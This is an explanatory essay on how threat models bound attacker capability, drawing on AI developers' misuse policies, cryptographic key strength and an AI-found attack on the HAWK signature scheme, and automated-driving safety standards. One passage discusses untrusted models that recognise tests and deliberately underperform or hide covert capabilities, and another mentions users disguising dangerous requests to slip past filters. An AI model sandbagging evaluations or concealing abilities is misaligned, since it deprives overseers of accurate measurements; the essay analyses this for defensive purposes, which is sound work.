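# How AI threat models set limits on what other actors can do

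## What a capability bound is and why threat models need one

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by which routes, and with what abilities, knowledge and access. Every threat model contains a capability bound, stated or unstated, which is the greatest ability an actor is assumed to have. The defence does not have to withstand anything beyond that bound. The AI developer Anthropic had to choose such bounds when it wrote its rules on catastrophic misuse. It had to decide whether the safeguards on its Claude models should stop a lone graduate, a well-funded team of experts, or a state.

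Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, ties a different actor to each level of model ability. Once a model can significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic wants a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Once a model can replace one of the few hundred specialists who could design a new weapon, the argument has to cover a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, it has to cover users supported by "top-tier states".

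Assuming a stronger actor means requiring stronger defences. Against the graduate, Anthropic recommends restrictions that are hard to bypass by jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards) and precautions against opportunistic theft of the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Against the funded team, the same measures must withstand well-staffed attackers, and the weights need security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. Even against the graduate, it offers no guarantees, because attackers keep adapting.

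A threat model is hard to use if it doesn't state its bound. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises firms to write down the skills, tools and resources that an attack requires, how capable the assumed attackers are, and which vulnerabilities and intentions the firms have considered. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) goes further, arguing that nobody can reliably interpret a test result without knowing which actor the testers had in mind. For example, if a tester lets a model attempt a task a hundred times and counts a single success as a pass, the test may fairly represent an attacker with money and several weeks, but five attempts might better represent someone in a hurry. Scores from two laboratories that allow different numbers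 of attempts will not be comparable, even though they look it.

### Capability, intent, knowledge and access

Capability is what an actor can do, and a single number can rarely describe it. Zhang splits it into skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A small cell of home-grown extremists might have little money and no laboratory but know the subject well and have months to work, so ranking actors on one scale from weak to strong will misplace it.

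Intent is separate from capability, and observers often cannot infer it from the work itself. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from snake venom toxins. A chemist who isolates such toxins may want a medicine or a poison. Threat models go wrong when they treat an assumption about intent as a bound on capability. The Frontier Model Forum found that developers' policies on cyberattacks generally set no thresholds for the most skilled and best-resourced groups. It notes that such groups may gain less from AI tools and may pay more attention to international norms, but could also do great harm. Respect for norms reflects a group's intent, which can change without the group learning anything new.

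The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by how much the attacker knows about the system under attack. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and works through the ordinary user interface. Gray-box attackers fall in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the trained parameters. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, and NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption, but researchers use it to test defences against the worst case.

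Access is what the actor can reach. NIST treats it as part of capability and lists forms ranging from control over the training data or source code to the ability only to send queries. Threat models should consider it separately because access can change overnight while skill stays the same. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's contractors worked with its models for eleven months without the filters that screen for biological weapons. The contractors did not become better biologists in that time, but they had access that ordinary users did not. A threat model that considered only actors' degrees and budgets would have missed this. In its advice to the industry, Anthropic recommends safeguards against a developer's own staff, including the chief executive, but only for developers whose models could automate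 the work of large research teams.

### Drivers, attackers and untrusted models

How well anyone can measure a bound depends on how the actor responds to the defence. Most drivers, for example, have no interest in the software of the car beside them. They brake late or drift out of their lane for unrelated reasons, and will do so at much the same rate next month. An engineer who has recorded enough drivers can predict others fairly well, because they come from about the same population and deploying the defence does not change that population very much.

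Attackers respond to defences by looking for gaps and exploiting them. Anthropic describes sophisticated users who know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, so a filter trained on past suspicious requests will face different ones in the future. Records of past attacks therefore describe people who faced older defences. Zhang raises this problem about catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used knowledge base of techniques from real cyber incidents. ATT&CK helps people respond to an incident, but a developer about to release a new model has to reason about adversaries who have not acted yet.

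The attackers' tools change as well. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" that used to separate state-sponsored operations from individuals. If that is right, a bound based on what lone hackers managed in 2023 was out of date within three years, even if the hackers' own skills had not improved.

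An untrusted model is an AI model whose good intentions its developers do not take for granted. Its capabilities are also harder to measure, because it may detect that it is in a test and behave differently, for instance by failing at a task it could do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes. Running more tests does not solve this problem, because if a model recognises them all as tests, the developer still only sees how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

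So the methods that work for traffic work poorly for attackers and untrusted models. The population of attackers shifts in response to the defence, and observations of an untrusted model may be misleading.

### Setting the bound too low or too high

If the bound is too low, the defence works as designed but still fails, because the real actor is stronger than the one its designers planned for. This error is easy to overlook because the defence passes tests that share the threat model's assumptions. For example, it passes tests against novices, and nobody has tested it against experts.

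The opposite error becomes visible immediately, mostly through user complaints. When Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, a filter redirected almost all biology questions to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon, and it had sophisticated actors in mind, including state weapons programmes. The filter mainly hindered students, doctors and people asking about their lab results. Anthropic knew this would happen and preferred it to delaying the launch by weeks or months.

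In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter on more detailed rules about harmless uses, and in its own tests the number of diverted biology questions fell by about 85%. The assumed adversary does not seem to have become any weaker. Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists still cannot use the model for much of their work. Most of the early disruption to legitimate use came from a filter too crude to tell a worried patient from a weapons scientist, and the rest came from the height of the bound. A high bound restricts legitimate use, but how much depends a good deal on how well the defence can tell harmless requests from dangerous ones.

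A bound can also be so high that nobody can show the defence meets it. In February 2026, as Zhang recounts, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clear answers to such questions might soon be difficult or impossible to get. Developers who cannot get a clear answer have to choose which error to risk. In its assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to build known weapons. Anthropic therefore applies the safeguards as though the model can.

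### Floors, estimates and ceilings

Evidence about what an actor can do comes in three strengths, and mistaking one for another causes a lot of confusion. A floor shows that someone has done something, so the true limit is at least that high. An estimate describes what is typical. A ceiling shows that nobody can do more, and a designer needs a ceiling to know where it is safe to stop.

Lower bounds on what actors can do are the easiest to establish. In September 2026 CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". The words "could support" leave the scientists' intentions open, but the case shows that the company is worried about use by people with scientific training. A threat model that considered no one more capable than a lone graduate would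 therefore set its bound too low. We can't tell from this case how much more capable the next group might be.

The Mythos 5.1 assessment contains both an estimate and an apparent ceiling. Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help in planning a catastrophic attack, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (insight that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median score of 2 is an estimate. Among the chemists, two rated the help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's and another gave it a 0, so even the typical value depends on whom one asks. Anthropic adds that no expert has yet given any model a 4. This does not establish a ceiling, because the panel was small and a different panel, or the same people with another month, might have found help that deserved a 4.

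Real ceilings come from physics or from proof. Tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake, whoever is driving. Cryptographers can prove that some schemes are secure under stated conditions. NIST notes that widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable security proofs, and that developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. Tests supply floors, in the terms used here. The machine learning professor David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

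### Exceedance probability and the rule of three

When no ceiling is available, a designer can still ask how often actors will exceed the bound. The exceedance probability is the chance that an actor or event exceeds a given bound. If X is the ability of a randomly chosen actor and b is the bound, this probability is P(X > b). Half of all actors exceed a bound set at the median ability, so an estimate of typical ability makes a poor bound.

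The probability of exceeding a capability bound means little without its unit, such as per encounter. Even a one-in-a-million chance per encounter gives a 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, chance of at least one exceedance over a million independent encounters.

Often the record contains no exceedance at all, and then people are tempted to write down zero. Medical statisticians have a standard correction, the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n independent observations, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. The reasoning is short. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n observations is (1 − p)^n. The largest p still compatible with the data, at this level of confidence, is the one that makes a clean record just 5% likely:

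(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 10,000 observations and no event, the limit is 3/10,000, or 300 in a million. A service with that test record that handles a million requests a day could still let through about 300 harmful answers daily. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million observations with no event.

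The result is a limit rather than an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower or even zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, cautions that the rule can make unobserved events look more frequent than they are. The guide also notes that the rule applies to subgroups. A subgroup has fewer observations, so its limit is higher. If only 100 of the 10,000 observations involve skilled attackers, the limit for skilled attackers is 3/100.

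The bound also holds only if the observers would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises people who pool medical studies to ask how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. Those questions can be answered reasonably well for drivers on a recorded stretch of road. But if an untrusted model hides an ability, observers won't detect it, and the number of observations, n, no longer supports a bound.

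Attackers break the assumption of independence, because once one person posts a working jailbreak, the next thousand attempts are copies of it. They also break the assumption that future observations will resemble past ones. Anthropic pays hundreds of outsiders to look for holes in its safeguards, but it says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it may one day have to stop actors more sophisticated than such methods can simulate, including state-sponsored groups with large teams. A month without findings from the outsiders limits what they can find, but not what a state-sponsored team can find, because no such team contributed observations.

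## Assuming the worst in cryptography and decision theory

Without observing any attackers, cryptographers assume limits on what attackers can do. They follow a principle that the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in the 19th century: a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that unlocks the messages. The American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Designs are hard to keep secret because many people build, sell and repair the equipment, and a leaked design can take years to replace, while a leaked key can be replaced quickly.

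Cryptographers assume that attackers have extensive access to a system as well as extensive knowledge of it. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the usual assumption for studying ciphers, the attacker can make the defender encrypt any message and see the result. In one line of research on AES, the most widely used cipher, the attacker can make 2^105 such requests, or about 4 × 10^31, which is more than any real defender could answer. Cryptographers measure the attacker's advantage, which is the probability of breaking the system minus the probability of doing so by guessing. They call a system secure if no attacker can gain more than a tiny advantage with a feasible amount of computation, and this limit on computation is the capability bound.

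### What a 128-bit key assumes

A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tries them one by one needs 2^128 attempts at worst and about 2^127 on average (Bernstein 2015). A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would take about 5 trillion years, and a million such machines would take 5 million years. Under NIST's general measure, a system has a security strength of S bits if breaking it takes roughly 2^S operations.

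Defenders can use such a high bound because each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds very little to their own. Moving from 112 to 128 bits multiplies the attacker's work by 65,536. According to AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025), part of the documentation for a security product, 112-bit strength is acceptable for protecting new data through 2030 under NIST's timetable and disallowed from 2031. Because the margin is so easy to add, defenders don't need a good estimate of which computers a hostile state will own in 2031.

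The number of operations also depends on what the attacker wants. Finding one particular key takes about 2^127 attempts. But if a trillion keys have all been used to encrypt the same known message, an attacker who needs only one of them can check each guess against them all and expect a hit after about 2^88 attempts. A bound that looks extremely safe for one user may therefore be less safe for a large population of users.

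All these figures assume that the attacker has no shortcut. Shannon proved that one cipher, the one-time pad, withstands even unlimited computation, but its key must be as long as all the messages it protects combined. Most ciphers in everyday use have no such proof. Some schemes have proofs that assume a mathematical problem is hard. If the problem turns out to be easier than people thought, the proof is still correct but the scheme is no longer secure. Attackers may therefore be able to do better than the best published attack, but cryptographers treat that attack as the limit because able people have spent years looking for a better one.

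### How the limit moved in 2026

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to resist quantum computers. In May 2026, after two rounds of expert review over two years, NIST advanced it to the third round of a competition for new standards. Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK "effectively cutting its key strength in half". Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. The Anthropic researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave project management advice.

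HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The public key describes a lattice while hiding its simplest set of directions, which is the secret key. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed in the paper *HAWK* that anyone who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice could attack a problem half the size, which would halve the number of security bits. Pulles was one of HAWK's designers, so the team knew about the danger, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry.

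Mythos found a way to compute such a symmetry from the public key alone. Straznickas and Weis explain in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that the attack first builds a second, smaller lattice in which the symmetry appears as one of the shortest vectors. It then searches for those vectors and uses the right one to recover a working secret key. The search takes most of the computation, and the amount it needs grows exponentially with the dimension. The attack reduces that dimension from 452 to 257 for HAWK-512 and from 940 to 513 for HAWK-1024.

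"Half" describes the dimension fairly well, but it only roughly describes the resources the new attack needs. Straznickas and Weis give two figures for those resources. One follows from their theorem, and the other, which is lower, relies on the usual rules of thumb about how such searches behave. Both figures count elementary logic operations and exclude memory.

| Version | Designers' estimate | New attack, from the theorem | New attack, by rules of thumb |
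|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | at most 2^108 | about 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | at most 2^182 | about 2^147 |

Anthropic considers both versions still impractical to attack. It did break HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge. The expected work fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million, and the program recovered secret keys within a few hours on one server. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition the next day, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026), a talk by a cryptographer at Tampere University. They could have doubled the key size to restore the old strength, but HAWK's main attraction was that it was small and fast, and a bound in cryptography is easy to raise only if the scheme has efficiency to spare.

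The attack required no fundamentally new mathematics. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes it as a more thorough use of existing tools, and Saarinen remarks that HAWK's own team knew most of the ingredients. The key idea was still easy to miss, and one of the model's worker agents dismissed it as infeasible before a second agent made it work. A threat model that limited attackers only by their computing power would have overlooked that a determined search for shortcuts had become easier.

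Defenders can use the same tools to check alleged attacks. In June 2026 four researchers conjectured that a different method could break HAWK in polynomial time, which would mean that larger keys add relatively little protection. Saarinen spent two days building the method with the help of AI models. If the conjecture were right, doubling the dimension from 8 to 16 should have multiplied the work by about eight, but a quantity that governs the number of attempts grew 361-fold. The method also failed in all 51 trials at dimension 16. Those failures alone are weak evidence, because by the rule of three they are compatible with a success rate of up to 6%, and the method had succeeded in only 0.7% of trials at dimension 8. The 361-fold growth is much better evidence against the conjecture. One of the four researchers later accepted that an assumption behind it was wrong.

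Older ciphers have held up better. Mythos also sped up the best attack on a version of AES with 7 of the usual 10 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, but that attack still needs an infeasible 2^105 requests, and the full cipher remains unbroken. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* argues that public-key systems such as HAWK are more exposed than ciphers like AES because they need tidy mathematical structure, and few people have examined some of the newer structures closely. A designer should therefore trust a claim of 128-bit security more for a cipher that has withstood attack since 2001 than for a scheme from 2022.

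### Choosing the bound that costs least

Guards, walls and human reviewers can't be made 65,536 times stronger for a negligible price, as a cryptographic key can by adding 16 bits. Where defence is expensive, a designer has to accept that some attackers will exceed the assumed bound on their capability, and can try to choose the bound that minimises the total cost of defence and breaches. Gordon and Loeb took a similar approach in 2002, weighing security spending against the probability of a breach, and cost arguments also appear in the rules for nuclear plants.

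Let c be the capability bound, on some scale of attacker ability. Attacks arrive at a rate of r a year, and each successful one causes a loss L. The exceedance probability G(c) is the share of attackers whose ability is above c, and K(c) is the yearly cost of a defence that stops everyone else. The expected total cost per year is

T(c) = K(c) + r × L × G(c)

Raising the bound increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest where a little more defence costs exactly as much as it saves:

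K′(c) = −r × L × G′(c)

Suppose there is one attack every ten years on average (r = 0.1), a successful attack costs $1 billion, G(c) = e^(−c), and defence costs $5 million a year for each unit of c. With no defence, the expected loss is $100 million a year. The condition, in millions of dollars, becomes 5 = 100 × e^(−c), so e^c = 20 and the best bound is ln 20, or about 3.0. One attacker in twenty exceeds this bound. The designer spends about $15 million a year on defence and still expects to lose $5 million a year to attacks.

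If a successful attack costs ten times as much, the best bound is ln 200, or about 5.3, and 0.5% of attackers remain above it. Spending on defence rises only to about $26 million, because in this example each further unit of c stops 63% of the remaining attackers.

In the $1 billion case, setting the bound one unit too low adds about $3.6 million a year to the total cost, while setting it one unit too high adds about $1.8 million. A designer who is unsure of the right bound should therefore lean towards the higher one.

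### The missing distribution

G(c) is the weak point because nobody has measured how attackers' abilities are distributed. Suppose the true function is 1/(1 + c)^2 instead of e^(−c). Average ability is the same, but more attackers have very high ability. The difference is small at a bound of 3.0, which 6% of attackers exceed instead of 5%. At a bound of 5.3, the share is 2.5% instead of 0.5%, so a designer who assumed e^(−c) would face five times as many successful attacks as planned.

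Waiting for data would not help much. To rule out an exceedance probability of 2.5% with the rule of three, the designer would need to see about 120 attacks with none above the bound. At one attack every ten years, that would take about 1,200 years.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) face this problem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, where they model attacks on banks that all use the same AI model. They call the attacker's AI capability the "single most important and least settled input" to their analysis, and the numbers they use for it are only illustrative. They hope that tests of AI models' hacking ability will eventually provide measured values.

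Past incidents are a poor guide to the worst attacks. Most attackers want money and pick easy targets, so their attacks make up most of the records. A state or saboteur who would attack the system that every bank shares appears rarely or never. Collecting more incidents of the usual kind would make a risk estimate look more precise without correcting this bias.

Even with a perfect G(c), expected cost might not be the right thing to minimise. At the bound of 3.0 in the example, the chance of a successful attack is 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5% a year. Bank regulators often look at expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Here it is $500 million over the worst 1% of years and the full $1 billion over the worst 0.5%. Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that once the probability of a catastrophic attack reaches the fraction of worst cases being averaged, expected shortfall no longer depends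 on ordinary attacks. A firm that could survive many small losses but not a single large one would have good reason to go above 3.0.

### When assuming the worst helps

A designer who can't assign probabilities to possible attacks can fall back on minimax, the rule of choosing the defence whose worst outcome is least bad. Cryptographers do roughly this when they assume the attacker has full knowledge and extensive access. This works in cryptography because good defences exist even against such an attacker and usually require few resources.

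In the $1 billion example, if there is no limit on the attacker's ability, the worst outcome is a successful attack however much the designer spends, because some attacker can exceed any bound. Minimax therefore selects the cheapest option, which is no defence at all, even though a bound of 3.0 cuts the expected yearly cost from $100 million to $20 million. Assuming unlimited ability is useful if some defence would still work. Otherwise, the designer can't use the assumption to tell a good defence from a useless one. Anyone who assumes that an untrusted model could do anything at all has the same problem.

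There are rules between the two extremes. Nagaraj and Lee start from a best guess about losses and let the attacker shift the odds towards worse ones, at a price. For a loss X, the resulting measure of risk is

ρ(X) = (1/δ) × ln E[e^(δX)]

where E is the average under the best guess and δ is larger when shifting the odds is cheaper for the attacker. With δ near zero, ρ is just the average loss. Take a loss that averages $1 billion and follows an exponential distribution, and measure it in billions. At δ = 0.5 the risk is about $1.4 billion, at δ = 0.9 it is about $2.6 billion, and from δ = 1 upwards it is infinite.

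An infinite result has the same problem as minimax, because every defence that leaves very large losses possible gets the same score. Capping the loss itself avoids this, for instance with a hard limit on how much money an AI agent can move. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the problem can be solved only with this kind of prevention. But their conclusion depends on assuming that losses have no upper limit, and a real firm can't lose more than it has.

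### Attackers who know the bound

An attacker gains little from learning that a system uses 128-bit keys, because nobody can perform 2^127 operations. That bound covers only the mathematics, so a sensible attacker would steal the key or exploit a mistake in the software instead. Before it worked on HAWK, Mythos had found such mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use for encryption.

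The cost formula treats attackers' abilities as fixed, but attackers who learn the bound can hire experts, buy equipment or wait for a better AI model in order to beat it. Suppose that in the $1 billion example each unit of ability costs an attacker $2 million and a success is worth $10 million to them. A bound of 3.0 costs $6 million to beat, so every attacker who knows about it pays that and succeeds. The designer then loses $100 million a year on top of the $15 million for defence, which is worse than having no defence. A bound slightly above 5 would cost the designer about $25 million a year and make the attack unprofitable.

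Against attackers who adapt, it is more useful to know what a success is worth to them than how able they are today. A designer can sometimes estimate that value for thieves. Nagaraj and Lee also consider states and saboteurs who hardly care about cost, and there may be no affordable bound that deters them.

Keeping the bound secret helps only for a while. Kerckhoffs's reasoning applies to buildings and procedures too, because guards, suppliers and inspectors all learn something about the defence, and a company can't rebuild its premises as quickly as it can change a key. Nagaraj and Lee therefore assume that the attacker knows the whole defence.

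They then show how such an attacker responds to better detection. In their model, the attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a route that the defender can monitor and one that the defender can't, and the second leads to irreversible harm. If both routes are equally rewarding at first and doubling the effort on a route raises its harm by about 41%, the attacker splits the effort evenly. If monitoring then cuts the return on the first route by 63%, the attacker puts 88% of the effort into the second. Total harm falls by about a quarter, but irreversible harm rises by about a third.

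This result depends on the attacker always spending the same effort. If monitoring made some attackers give up, irreversible harm might fall too. Prevention does better in the model because it makes the attack harder and less rewarding. If a bank removes half of an AI agent's power to do irreversible damage, the rate of catastrophes falls by three quarters, because half of the attacks that would have worked now fail and attackers, with less to gain, put in half the effort.

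## Using driving data to bound how other road users behave

Nobody has measured how much attackers' abilities vary, but researchers can measure how hard drivers brake by filming traffic from a drone. Designers of automated cars can therefore base their capability bounds on recordings of real traffic. They usually set these bounds well below what other road users could physically do. Most drivers could brake much harder than they normally do, but a car that allowed for every possible move by other road users could hardly drive at all.

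Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway. If the other drivers decide to steer into it, nothing it does can prevent a crash. The only way to rule this out is to stay parked. Pedestrians create the same problem in town. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s needs 0.7 seconds to step into a lane one metre away. A car at 50 km/h travels about 9 m in that time, which is too short a distance to stop in even if it brakes at once.

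### What a braking limit costs in metres

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. They proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules under which an automated car never causes a crash as long as other road users stay within reasonable limits. The simplest rule concerns the distance to the car in front. In the worst case RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes, the rear car speeds up for a moment before reacting, and then both brake to a stop. The minimum safe distance is

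d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, and b_r is the least braking it applies afterwards. The capability bound is b_f, the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

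Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the rear car has a response time of 1 s, accelerates at 2 m/s² during it and then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 31 m while responding and 128 m while braking, or 159 m in all. A front car that brakes at 6 m/s² covers 75 m before it stops, so the rear car needs a gap of 84 m. If the front car might brake at 8 m/s², the gap has to be about 103 m, or 114 m at 10 m/s². A gap of 159 m would be enough even if the front car could stop instantly.

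These gaps are longer than the ones people leave. Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, found that drivers on highways in Michigan stay 1.42 seconds behind the car in front on average, which is 43 m at this speed. Other drivers would probably keep moving into a gap of 84 m. If every car is 5 m long, a lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour with gaps of 84 m, about 900 with gaps of 114 m, and nearly 2,300 with the average human gap.

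Assuming a low limit on the front car's braking lets the rear car follow more closely, but the rear car may crash if the front car brakes harder than that. If the rear car keeps a gap of 84 m and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of the assumed 6 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 44 km/h, provided the rear car brakes no harder than planned. Designers can also shorten the gap by improving their own car. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², the rear car would need a gap of only 50 m, even if the front car braked at 10 m/s².

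*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that a car following the RSS rules will not hit the car in front, provided the front car stays within an assumed braking limit. Designers cannot derive that limit from a theorem, but one option is to base it on physics. A German regulation lets them assume that cars in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which is about what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) warns against allowing for a race car that brakes at 4g (39 m/s²), because almost nobody will ever follow one and, in the example, doing so would require a gap of 148 m.

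### What IEEE 2846 asks designers to assume

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846-2022, a standard on what automated cars should assume about other road users. It covers reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which IEEE (2022) defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The words "technically possible" exclude cars that brake at 4g on ordinary tyres. The rest of the definition excludes behaviour that is possible but practically never happens, although the standard does not specify how rare behaviour must be to be excluded.

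The standard describes a few common situations, such as following another road user, driving next to one, meeting oncoming traffic and approaching a junction where parked cars or buildings hide people from view. For each situation, it lists what the designer has to bound. For following another vehicle, the list contains only how hard that vehicle brakes. For driving next to a cyclist, it includes sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. These are minimum assumptions, so designers can add more.

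IEEE leaves the numbers to designers, which makes sense because drivers and road surfaces differ from place to place. But two companies can then follow the standard even if one allows for braking of 5 m/s² and the other for 9 m/s². Even with perfectly chosen limits, a car could fail to see a lorry, and according to the working group's IEEE page, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee that the whole system is safe.

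A companion document, IEEE 3321, helps designers choose values. It is a recommended practice, which is weaker than a standard (IEEE, 2025). The designer first works out which situations and road users matter where the car will operate, then decides which assumptions apply and how to update them as a situation develops. For example, a cyclist approaching a parked van is more likely to swerve than one on an empty road. Finally, the designer finds values and checks them against a target for the car's performance.

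The amendment IEEE 2846a adds lane changes and more types of road user. Omitting lane changes was a serious gap, because a car that cuts in can make a safe distance dangerous in a second or two. The amendment came out in May 2026, according to a status report from IEEE (2026). The report lists eight companies with votes in the working group, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, while regulators occasionally attend as observers. So the industry largely decides which behaviours count, and each company largely sets its own limits.

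### Limits from three hours of video

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied the standard's method to real traffic and knew of no earlier attempt to do so. They used UniD, a set of drone recordings of a street with a 50 km/h speed limit on a university campus in Aachen, Germany. The recordings cover almost three hours on weekdays and show 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

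The researchers chose four situations from the standard and adapted them to the street. In each one, they kept only the motions that could bring another road user closer to the automated car. A program then treated each recorded car in turn as the automated car, searched for moments that matched one of the situations, and stored the motions of the people and vehicles around that car. The researchers used the largest stored value for each upper limit.

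| Situation | Other road user | Cases | Motion | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alongside | Pedestrian | 4,416 | Sideways speed | 0.22 m/s |
| Following | Vehicle | 328 | Braking | 2.01 m/s² |
| Following | Cyclist | 132 | Braking | 2.46 m/s² |
| Being followed | Vehicle behind | 352 | Acceleration | 2.66 m/s² |
| Crossing without a crosswalk | Pedestrian | 1,464 | Speed | 8.24 m/s |
| Crossing without a crosswalk | Cyclist | 173 | Speed | 13.13 m/s |

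The braking limit of 2.01 m/s² is about how hard a driver brakes for a red light. It is the largest value in the 328 cases observed so far, so more filming could raise it but not lower it. If the cases are independent, the chance that the next one exceeds the limit is 1 in 329, though by the rule of three the true probability could be as high as 0.9%.

Nobody should use a braking limit of 2.01 m/s² for the front car on a motorway, because the resulting safe distance is too short. At 30 m/s, the RSS formula gives a distance of zero, though strictly it does not apply there, because its derivation assumes that the front car may brake harder than the rear car. A direct calculation gives about 6 m, which a car at that speed covers in a fifth of a second.

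Some other limits depend on how the researchers defined the situations. Pedestrians alongside the car never moved towards it faster than 0.22 m/s, but this situation covers only people whose paths should not cross the car's. Anyone who stepped into the road belongs to the crossing situation, where sideways accelerations reached 6.04 m/s². A car on the street cannot determine in advance which group a pedestrian will belong to. The braking limit has the same problem, because the IEEE overview defines the car-following situation as one that requires no emergency manoeuvre.

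The method also produced lower limits, including a minimum of 0.0001 m/s² for how hard a vehicle behind will brake. A car that slowed at that rate from 50 km/h would need almost 1,000 km to stop. The drivers behind could obviously brake harder but had no reason to at that moment, so recordings of calm traffic contain very little information about what people do when they have to stop.

Measurement errors matter too, because the largest recorded value, which sets the limit, may be an error. One pedestrian's acceleration was recorded as 6.45 m/s², which could be a real dash across the road or a tracking error. In *Highway traffic data*, Kruber, Wurst and colleagues (2019) checked for such errors in highD, a collection of drone recordings from German motorways. They inspected by hand 36 vehicle tracks in which a collision seemed less than 0.8 seconds away, and discarded five because the software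 had misidentified objects. Five errors among about 110,000 tracks would hardly change an average, but any one of them could have set a limit.

### Larger samples and the choice of percentile

Huang and colleagues had far more data, with 161,009 episodes of one car following another, recorded by 98 cars around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They also avoided relying on single extreme values by taking, for each driver, the level that only the hardest 2.5% of that driver's braking exceeded. They then fitted a curve to show how this level varied between drivers. This level averaged 2.81 m/s² on highways and 2.64 m/s² on local roads.

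Some drivers brake much harder than these averages. The fitted curve puts one driver in a hundred above 5.7 m/s² on highways and one in a thousand above 8.6 m/s². The second figure is extrapolated from the curve, since the data cover only 98 cars. Even these drivers exceed their own level in 2.5% of their braking.

The sample probably leaves out some of the most dangerous moments. Huang and colleagues kept only episodes that lasted more than 50 seconds, with no car cutting in and the two cars' speeds within 10 m/s of each other. These criteria are reasonable for their aim of studying ordinary habits, but they would exclude a driver who comes up fast behind a queue and brakes hard.

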